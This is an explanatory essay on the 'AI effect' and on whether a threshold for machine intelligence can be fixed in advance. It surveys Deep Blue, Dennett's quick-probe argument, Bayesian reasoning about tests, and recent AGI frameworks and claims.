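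Davis had the best evidence against Deep Blue. Writing after the 1996 match, he pointed out that it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. (The bishop can't, because it moves diagonally.) The machine could produce an excellent next move without being able to answer this beginner's question. Davis thought Kasparov had won that match because he could step back from the play and work out where his opponent was weak. He added that this ability to abstract would matter just as much even if a later program won.

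### The origin of the saying

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1961) suggested why a successful machine might get little credit. To him, "intelligence" meant little more than the "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a theorem tends to look trivial once people really understand its proof. He thought the question of what intelligence "really is" was more about aesthetics or dignity than anything technical.

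Minsky expected the feeling of mystery to weaken for people too, once we understood how they work, and he did not conclude that machines can't think. His remark is therefore a warning against calling a machine unintelligent because we know how it works.

The best-known version of the idea is "Tesler's theorem", usually quoted as "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". The computer scientist Larry Tesler says in *CV*, a page on his website, that he was misquoted and actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, traces the familiar wording to Hofstadter's 1979 book and finds a similar remark, attributed to the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, in 1971. Many people now credit John McCarthy with another version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", but the earliest attribution O'Toole found dates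 from October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

The misquotation is about a research field, and read that way, the effect is fairly harmless. O'Toole gives the example of programs that factor polynomials and solve integrals. Researchers made such good progress on them that the work moved from AI to the study of algorithms, much as a solved problem leaves any research agenda. Tesler's original is about intelligence itself, and it implies that no machine could ever qualify.

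### Three explanations of the AI effect

One explanation is that some tasks turn out not to require a mind, though people thought they did. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* claims that Deep Blue has no more of a mind than a flowerpot, and concludes that machines can do all sorts of things we thought only minds could do. If this is right, the AI effect is a series of discoveries that particular tasks don't require a mind.

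Tesler says people raise the bar to protect human uniqueness. Many define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has similarly argued that people downgrade a skill to a mere mechanical ability to keep humanity distinct. The theologian Paolo Benanti makes a stronger charge in *Our crisis in the face of the thinking machine paradox*, saying that we redefine intelligence to exclude machines that begin to show it.

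Hofstadter had such a motive in 1996. After giving up on chess as a test of intelligence, he placed music and literature above it because he thought they required a soul, and he said he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer created either at an artistic level. But people with a motive can still have good reasons, and Hofstadter was right that chess had not required the general intelligence he expected.

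A third possibility is that the concept of intelligence has changed. Hoekenga explains that many early AI researchers focused on intellectual pursuits such as chess and hoped the results would help explain more basic abilities such as vision and language. When computers mastered chess before those basic abilities, breadth and everyday abilities came to seem more important. Scientific American notes that the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win, and that it later became a common name for a system that could learn and act across many domains.

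Sometimes a concept that looks new is an old one that people had never spelled out. The blog post *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, gives an example from a university seminar on friendship with chatbots. A student who had close friends online realized that she and they had always assumed they would meet if one of them traveled near the other. Nobody had needed to list this as part of friendship until there were "friends" who could not travel.

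These explanations predict different behavior. If people are learning about tasks, they should downgrade a task only when the machine that does it turns out to lack the other abilities they expected. If they are protecting human uniqueness, they should downgrade it regardless of how the machine does it or what else it can do. If the concept has changed, they should apply the new concept to people as well.

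Benanti also mentions that people get used to progress. They compare each new model with one from a few months earlier, so even a large improvement seems ordinary. This may explain why people are less amazed, but it gives them no reason to change their standards.

### Dennett's quick probe

Daniel Dennett explained the logic of such tests in a 1985 chapter, later reprinted as *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004). Intelligent behavior takes too many forms to check them all, so we use a quick probe, a single task chosen because nothing could pass it without being able to do many other intelligent things.

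Dennett compared this to a test for great cities. Suppose you call a city great if, on any given day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports event, and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that has all of them will almost certainly have good libraries, theaters and restaurants too, which would take much longer to check. The test stops working if a small town hires musicians, athletes and a chef, and rents a cheap Rembrandt. The town would pass without being a great city, and we would be right to drop the test.

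People had assumed that a machine able to play championship chess would have other intelligent abilities too, and Deep Blue likewise showed that this assumption was wrong. They could accept this without changing their idea of intelligence. Hofstadter had valued championship chess as a sign of general intelligence, and he could still value general intelligence after learning that chess was a poor sign of it.

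Dennett thought the assumption was safe for Turing's test as long as the judges could ask about anything, but he distrusted versions limited to a narrow subject. A chess match is limited in this way, because the interrogator can test the machine only on chess, and only by making moves. Kasparov could have quickly exposed Deep Blue's limits if he had been allowed to ask it questions in words, such as what a bishop is.

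Dropping a test has a drawback, however. *Turing's Brainchild* compares the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, which lets everyone see whether the ball went in. A test is useful because it replaces delicate judgments with clear results, and it loses this advantage if people argue about the rules after every result.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a test loses when unintelligent systems can pass it:

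odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of intelligent systems ÷ pass rate of other systems)

Suppose intelligent systems pass a test 90% of the time and other systems pass 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is intelligent by 90. If it turns out that the other systems pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The table shows the results for 1,000 systems, of which 100 are intelligent.

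| Pass rate of other systems | Intelligent systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 90/99, or 91% |
| 60% | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 90/630, or 14% |

The intelligent systems do equally well in both rows. All that has changed is what we know about the others.

Failing the test is still informative. At the 60% rate, 10 intelligent systems and 360 others fail, so a system that fails has less than a 3% chance of being intelligent. A test can therefore become nearly useless for showing that a system is intelligent while remaining good at ruling out intelligence, provided nothing incidental caused the failure.

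Even weak evidence adds up. If passing a test multiplies the odds that a system is intelligent by 1.5, passing ten independent tests multiplies them by about 58, which raises a 10% chance to about 86%. Someone who dismisses each test because it proves nothing alone can therefore miss strong evidence. But the tests have to be independent, because if a system can pass all ten with the same trick, the ten passes provide little more evidence than one.

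The pass rate also depends on which systems we are considering. Among people, playing championship chess is still a good sign of a capable mind, because people can't search 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue's win is evidence about machines built to search, so it should not lower our opinion of grandmasters.

To say that unintelligent systems often pass a test, we must already know that the systems that passed are unintelligent. Someone who is certain that no machine is intelligent will count every machine that passes as unintelligent, so each success will make the test seem weaker and no result could change that person's mind. To avoid this, we need evidence from outside the test. In Deep Blue's case, the beginner's question about bishops provided it.

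### Conditions for a fair revision

A reason for raising the bar is more likely to be a correction than an evasion if it meets three conditions:

- It applies to people too. If a fact about a machine's method disqualifies the machine, the same fact about a person's method should count against the person.
- It names an ability that someone can test, so that a future machine could turn out to have it.
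- Nobody invented it after the result just to explain the result away.

The last condition is too strict if read literally, because people often learn what is wrong with a test only when something passes it. *Summits and Goalposts* offers a better version, based on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programs. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles, called epicycles, to fit the planets' observed motions, but the additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who relied on Newton's laws also made a change after the fact, by proposing an unknown planet. But they calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. A late revision is acceptable if it leads to a new prediction that could fail.

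Dropping chess because Deep Blue was narrow meets all three conditions. We would also hesitate to call a person generally intelligent if they played brilliant moves but could not say what checkmate was. Anyone could test for the missing abilities by asking the machine about bishops or trying to teach it another game. Davis had named these abilities a year before Deep Blue won the rematch. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, Selmer Bringsjord responded to the win by proposing the ability to create, for example by writing fiction, as the true test. He proposed this after the result, but it was a prediction that later machines could prove wrong.

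The other case comes from *On being wrong about AI*, where the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes academic colleagues who allow that language models might automate most white-collar work. They think this would show more about the drudgery of such work than about the power of AI, and they add that the models will never touch the highest reaches of human creativity. That prediction is fair in that it names an ability and a machine could prove it wrong, but it sets too high a bar for intelligence, since most people never reach those heights either. The remark about drudgery is an evasion, because nobody applies it to people. We would consider a person who could do most office jobs extraordinarily able. Although the colleagues made the remark before the result, an excuse prepared in advance can protect a belief as well as one invented later. They could repair it by saying which parts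 of office work need real intelligence and predicting that the models will fail at those parts. Aaronson is summarizing his opponents, and some of them may have made such a prediction.

Many complaints about "moving the goalposts" ignore this difference, and *Summits and Goalposts* calls the charge "too quick". It compares tests like chess to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. It counts Chollet's ARC tests as progressive because each new version sets out in advance what machines should still find hard. That justifies making new tests, but it doesn't show that machines that pass them lack intelligence. A skilled designer might keep finding tasks that are hard for a very intelligent machine, just as one could for a very intelligent person.

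People who make the charge also tend to treat many people as one. In 1997 Searle still held the view he had held in 1980, and McDermott was judging Deep Blue by its breadth. Different people praised chess in 1958 and dismissed it in 1997, but a reader who saw both judgments might think that somebody had moved the goalposts. The charge is fairer against someone who accepted a test in advance and then rejected the result, as Hofstadter did, with good reason, in the case of chess.

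Scientific American quotes a friend of its writer who says that if today's systems were taken back to 1995, most people would call their intelligence humanlike. He is probably right, but people in 1995 had never met a machine that could talk fluently about everything, so they would have relied on signs that only humans had ever shown. Their astonishment would show what they expected those signs to mean, but sincere expectations can be wrong, as Kasparov's about chess were in 1989.

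Critics who dismissed Deep Blue because it could do only one thing named breadth as the missing ability, so to revise the bar fairly, they should also give some credit to a machine that has breadth. If they now say that breadth doesn't matter either, they need a new reason that meets the same conditions.

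## Can a threshold for machine intelligence be fixed in advance?

A threshold that everyone accepted in advance would prevent most arguments about moved goalposts. People can agree on one for a particular purpose, and since 2023 researchers have written down several, some with exact pass marks and one with a deadline. Fixing a threshold for intelligence in general is much harder. The word "intelligence" is vague, publishing a test changes what developers train for, people disagree about which humans a machine should match, and there may be no single scale on which to set a threshold.

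### Clear from afar, disputed on arrival

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, because it lies in the same direction however it is defined. Near the end of the trip, the passengers may discover that one of them meant San Francisco and another meant San Jose. Even if they agree on where the car is, they may then disagree about whether they have arrived.

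Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts for the same reason. When researchers began using the term in the early 2000s, every existing system was narrow, so any of the definitions gave them the right general direction. Machines' abilities have since improved unevenly. Had they improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, machines might have met all the definitions at about the same time, even though the definitions differ. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work but never had an idea as original as Einstein's could meet OpenAI's definition but not his.

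Some people take disagreement about AGI as a sign that it is near. In a LessWrong discussion, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, one reader replies that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, and that this doesn't show it is near. This is a good reply, because disagreement shows that a term is vague, and it is evidence that AGI is near only if we have other reasons to think we were getting closer. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* questions whether there is a point of arrival at all, on the grounds that no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world would mark it.

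People can still set a threshold for a vague concept. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. For example, people used to count whales as fish because whales live in the sea, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excluded whales and was more useful to them. Carnap thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory than the alternatives, but not right or wrong. He judged it by its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness in science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence by how fast someone runs 100 meters would be exact and simple, but it would have almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

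By this standard, two groups could set different bars for machine intelligence without being mistaken, as long as each said which bar it was using. Toner goes further and recommends replacing the term AGI with specific milestones, such as AI that can do all AI research without people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

### Tests that become training targets

Once a test is public, developers can train for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on data very similar or identical to the test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 published questions, and its developers train it on 30 of the others until it has memorized the answers. It now scores 90%, but it would still score about 60% on new questions of the same kind.

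A test can also attract so much honest effort that the meaning of a good score changes. ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities to its puzzles, and that several large laboratories had similar projects. The best score in its contest rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Those teams may have made the real advances that the prize was meant to encourage, but a score is a less reliable sign of a system's other abilities when its developers targeted that test.

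Keeping test questions secret helps, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends private test sets and an independent audit of the tasks and results. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. Such a benchmark is hard to train for, but it weakens the idea of a bar fixed in advance, because testers can add tasks until the machine fails one.

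A driving test deals with both problems. The learner knows the maneuvers and the number of mistakes allowed but not the route, which the examiner chooses on the day. The examiner can't add harder requirements because the learner is driving well. Similarly, testers could publish the kinds of tasks, the method of choosing them and the pass mark, and keep only the questions secret. Hendrycks and colleagues do something like this. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system with fresh examples. They accept the drawback that different graders may arrive at different scores.

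### Which people should a machine match?

"Human-level" could refer to a typical adult, an expert or the best that any human has done. Researchers often express the choice in percentiles. A system at the 50th percentile does at least as well as half of the comparison group, so the result depends on who is in the group. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

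A system can look ordinary or exceptional depending on whom it is compared with. Suppose that 2 in every 100 adults can program, and that a system programs better than half of those who can. It is at the 50th percentile among programmers but at the 99th among all adults, because it beats the 98 who can't program and one of the two who can.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults. Hassabis's definition is much more demanding, because it requires the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including those of Einstein and Mozart. A person who falls short of that is still intelligent, so it can't be the bar for intelligence, although it may be a reasonable goal for a company.

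Even a bar set at the median can be strict if a system has to clear it in many abilities at once. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten as matching at least half of their sample. But few people in the sample would clear that bar. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be above the median in every one. The real share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in 11. Even then, more than 90% of adults would fall short, which makes the bar an odd definition of "human-level".

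The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares intelligence to health, because both words describe something and also praise it. The paper argues that any definition of AGI therefore includes a judgment about which abilities are worth having. For example, Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. No measurement could show which requirement is right, but people who disagree about such a choice can still state it openly before anyone runs the test.

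Testers also have to decide whether the humans may use tools. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who had no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because the real alternative is a driver who has them. A memory test, though, would no longer test memory if people could use a search engine.

### One scale or many?

A threshold that covers several abilities needs a rule for combining their scores, and the rule can determine the result. Suppose two systems take tests of mathematics, long-term memory and social judgment, each marked out of 100. The last three columns show each system's overall score under a different set of weights.

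| System | Mathematics | Memory | Social judgment | Equal weights | Mathematics counts half | Memory counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 62.5 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 67.5 | 72.5 |

With equal weights, the systems tie. If mathematics counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each, A scores 45 + 10 + 20 = 75 and leads. If memory counts for half, B leads by ten points.

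Now suppose the pass mark is an average of 70, with equal weights, so both systems pass. If a system must instead score at least 50 in every ability, A fails because it scored 40 for memory. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is reasonable when one ability can substitute for another. Someone who reasons well can often work out a fact they have forgotten. But an assistant that forgets its instructions overnight can't make up for that with mathematics. With a minimum for every ability, that assistant would fail, but so would a system with a weakness that hardly matters, and the test would become harder to pass with each ability added to the list.

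In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such rule is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they see no neutral way to list and weight the countless possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. They don't think a more elaborate formula, such as one that penalizes serious weaknesses, would avoid the problem.

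Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. "Strange" describes how much a system differs from humans without ranking it. Some image classifiers give absurd labels to pictures altered too slightly for people to notice. Critics took this as proof that the programs had not learned the concepts, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

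If they are right, a single task is a poor bar for machine intelligence, because neither a bizarre failure nor a success, such as a high IQ test score or a win at chess, shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue convincingly against an exact universal score, but some systems can still be ranked. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability in a list, and better on some, no choice of weights can rank it lower. Hendrycks and colleagues rated OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The choice of weights affects the ranking only when each system is better than the other at something, as in most comparisons between current AI and people.

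A single scale loses less information if abilities tend to rise and fall together. In people they do to some extent, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor called *g*. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who disagrees, as saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities can even work against each other, since young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. For machines, Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many abilities correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in training. This is some evidence for a common factor in how the systems improve, but it doesn't show that their abilities are related to each other in the way ours are.

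*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes of this kind to two conceptions of intelligence. Realists believe that intelligence is a single universal process that scientists can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Oldenburg and colleagues find this assumption in Legg and Hutter's work and in Chollet's. Pluralists believe that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular setting, and that they have no common measure.

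The desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has traveled. This works well on open sand but would work badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are a better guide. A realist would say that the ant and a forest animal solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different methods. A pluralist would reply that the shared problem exists only in the scientist's description, because the animals have different needs.

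A realist can therefore hope to find the correct scale and mark a threshold on it, while a pluralist can set thresholds only for particular tasks and settings. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word can't be used to tell them apart.

Realists and pluralists could agree on a bar without settling their dispute. Similarly, the decathlon combines ten events using published scoring tables, and people can accept the winner without believing in a single athletic ability. But officials choose those tables. When they introduced new ones in the 1980s, Daley Thompson's performance at the 1984 Olympics moved ahead of Jürgen Hingsen's world record, although neither man's times and distances had changed.

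### The observer's part

A bar also needs someone to judge whether a system has cleared it. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing suggested that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are hardly tempted to call it intelligent, so two people could disagree about the same machine because one of them had worked out its rules. He proposed a small experiment in which a weak chess player tries to tell whether the opponent is another weak player or a person following a written program by hand.

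The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence somewhat like color. Roughly, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in good light. On this reading, a thing is intelligent if suitable observers, in suitable conditions, respond to it as intelligent. People could fix such a threshold in advance, but they would have to specify the observers as carefully as the task. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, online participants took GPT-4.5 for the human somewhat more often than undergraduates did, even though both groups were tested in the same way. Observers' responses also change as they get used to machines.

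Turing's remark, like Desmond and Haslam's account of intelligence as a label for surprising solutions, is most convincing as a description of how people judge intelligence. If "intelligent" means only that a system has certain abilities, the judgment need not depend on the observer once the testers have chosen which abilities to measure.

### DeepMind's levels and faculties

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to replace the single threshold with a grid. One dimension is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, which has six levels:

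- Level 0, No AI: ordinary software, such as a calculator.
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

"Levels of AGI" rated Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Exceptional (Level 4) but narrow. It rated the chatbots of September 2023 as general but only Emerging, because they were competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but weaker at most others. A revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4 but kept these ratings and still listed Competent AGI, the level closest to most people's idea of AGI, as not yet achieved. The rated chatbots are now more than three years old.

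The grid separates depth from breadth, so excelling at chess can't make up for being unable to do anything else. Its ratings also don't depend on how a system works, so Block's lookup machine would rate highly, as it would under Legg and Hutter's formula.

Morris and colleagues do not specify the exact share of tasks on which a system must meet their threshold. They say that a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but elsewhere they say that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%. A system that reached the 50th percentile on 70% of tasks would pass by the first description and probably fail by the second. They also leave the choice of tasks to others, so two careful testers could still give the same system different levels.

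Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Testers would give machines and people the same tasks under the same conditions, then plot a profile showing where each machine falls among the people in each faculty.

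A profile avoids the problem of weights, because nobody has to add the faculties together. Burnell and colleagues also hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. If a system with poor social cognition could do all such tasks, the hypothesis would be false and they would have to revise the list.

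The framework's published profiles describe hypothetical systems, so it has not yet been used to judge a real one. In March 2026, good tests for several faculties did not exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to create them. The contest covered executive functions, attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, whose team won the prize for executive functions. Half of the profile therefore depended on tests that had yet to be written.

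When those tests exist, people will probably argue about the harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they admit this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. A system that can search the internet might get full marks for remembering historical events without remembering any. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* addresses the opposite claim, that a model is already intelligent enough and lacks only the right software around it. Todd answers that if nobody has built that software, we don't yet have AGI, by which he means a system that one would hire over a human for almost any job. He is right about such a system, but a model could have an ability that nobody has yet found a way to use.

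### Ten abilities, ten percent each

Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, including Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, offer the most exact of the current definitions. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

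| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

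The list usefully includes abilities that people find too easy to mention. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, which a person does every day. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia. They note that developers hide it by letting a model hold huge amounts of text in its working memory, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to weeks of experience.

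Equal weights are only one possibility, as they acknowledge. GPT-5 would score 90% (36 out of 40) if only the first four abilities in the table counted, and 35% (21 out of 60) if only the other six did. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI", but that refers to its share of the points and doesn't tell us how hard the rest will be to gain. They might take one breakthrough or twenty years.

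However, the weights don't affect the threshold itself, because under any weights a system reaches 100% only by getting full marks for all ten abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weighting therefore applies to the scores of 27% and 57% but not to the definition of AGI. People can still dispute which abilities belong on the list and what earns full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not merely someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore fall short of the "well-educated adult" standard, perhaps because they can't keep a beat or have forgotten their calculus.

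Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models that people were then arguing about had no official score under the most exact definition.

### A bet on ten tasks

In December 2024 Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide. Four of the tasks come from a list of five that Marcus had proposed in 2022, which Morris and colleagues discuss:

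- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a description in ordinary language;
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The bet omits the fifth task on the old list, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The six new tasks are to write short biographies without inventing facts, write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, learn almost any new video game within hours, and produce, with little or no human help, Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.

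The bet's advantage over a definition is that two people who expected different outcomes agreed on its terms before either knew the result. Its tasks also cover very different kinds of work, so no single trick would be enough. But the pass mark of eight is higher than it looks, because only seven of the tasks don't involve work of prize-winning quality. AI would need at least one achievement that very few people ever manage, so hardly any human could pass. And if different systems may do different tasks, a win for Brundage wouldn't show that any one of them was general.

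Marcus and Brundage fixed the list and the date, but they left the vaguest words for the judges to interpret, and events have already shown where the judges may have trouble. Models have learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 very quickly, but those are much simpler than most commercial video games. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations follows a different argument from the written proof that came with it, so it presumably would not count as a conversion of that proof. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or computer science, so someone has to decide whether the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was "Nobel-caliber".

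### Rediscovering general relativity

Hassabis has proposed a test of originality, which Burnell and colleagues leave out of their ten faculties because it is hard to measure objectively. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by about 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

The design addresses the worry that a model is repeating what it has read, since nobody had written the answer down. It also provides an objective check. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives that figure, so the check is whether the model can produce the theory and derive the number from it.

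In practice the test would be hard to run. A few later sentences, perhaps from the preface to a reprinted book, could give the idea away, so the developers would have to check the dates of an enormous amount of text. There is also far less text from before 1911 than companies use to train current models, and a model could fail for lack of data. The wording of the question matters too. Einstein had decided for himself that gravity needed a new theory, and by 1907 he had noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. If the prompt asked the model to combine the observation about free fall with this geometry, the model would skip a large part of Einstein's work.

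As with any generate-and-test method, the result would also depend on how many attempts the model made and who checked them. A model that proposed a handful of theories and used Mercury's orbit to choose among them would be much more impressive than one that proposed a million and relied on a physicist who knew the answer to pick the right one.

A clean pass would be very strong evidence that a machine can originate deep ideas, and would be hard to explain as memorization. It would not show that the machine could also run a household or comfort a friend, which Hassabis's own definition of AGI requires. A failure would show little about intelligence, because every physicist in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and almost none found the theory.

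## Have current systems already reached human-level intelligence?

During 2026, several people announced that machines had crossed the threshold for intelligence, though there is no agreement on what that threshold is. Four researchers made the most detailed case in the journal *Nature* in February. Executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made much briefer claims in September. Some critics disputed the definitions, while the research group Epoch AI tested whether the latest models could do its own office work.

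### The case in *Nature*

"Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" concludes that it does. It was written by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes their explanation that this takes both breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly in them.

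To judge how much breadth and depth is enough, they used clear examples of what has general intelligence (people) and what doesn't (a pocket calculator). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. This is reasonable, since we can tell a heap of sand from three grains without deciding how many grains make a heap. But clear examples help most with cases that resemble them. A language model is far broader than a calculator, yet it has gaps that hardly any person has, such as being unable to remember yesterday's conversation unless it has been saved.

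Instead of a single test, they proposed three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

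They argued that the leading models had already reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be necessary because few people reach it. Since the machine proofs later that year, the third level no longer looks clearly out of reach.

They also said that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every task, working like a human brain or surpassing people. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. Their last principle was fairness. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so they thought we should judge machines the same way.

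### Bodies, goals and learning

Some critics think that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues called this view an anthropocentric bias because it treats a human feature as essential. People would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive ability, the alien might be very intelligent and still not meet their definition.

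Story has found a real gap. They could answer that "almost all" leaves room for missing physical skills, or that such skills aren't cognitive, but then their conclusion depends on which skills they count. Feser objects more generally that they never explain what "cognitive" means. If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, he says, the definition is circular. Their list of domains gives the word some content, but it doesn't settle whether packing a suitcase is a cognitive task.

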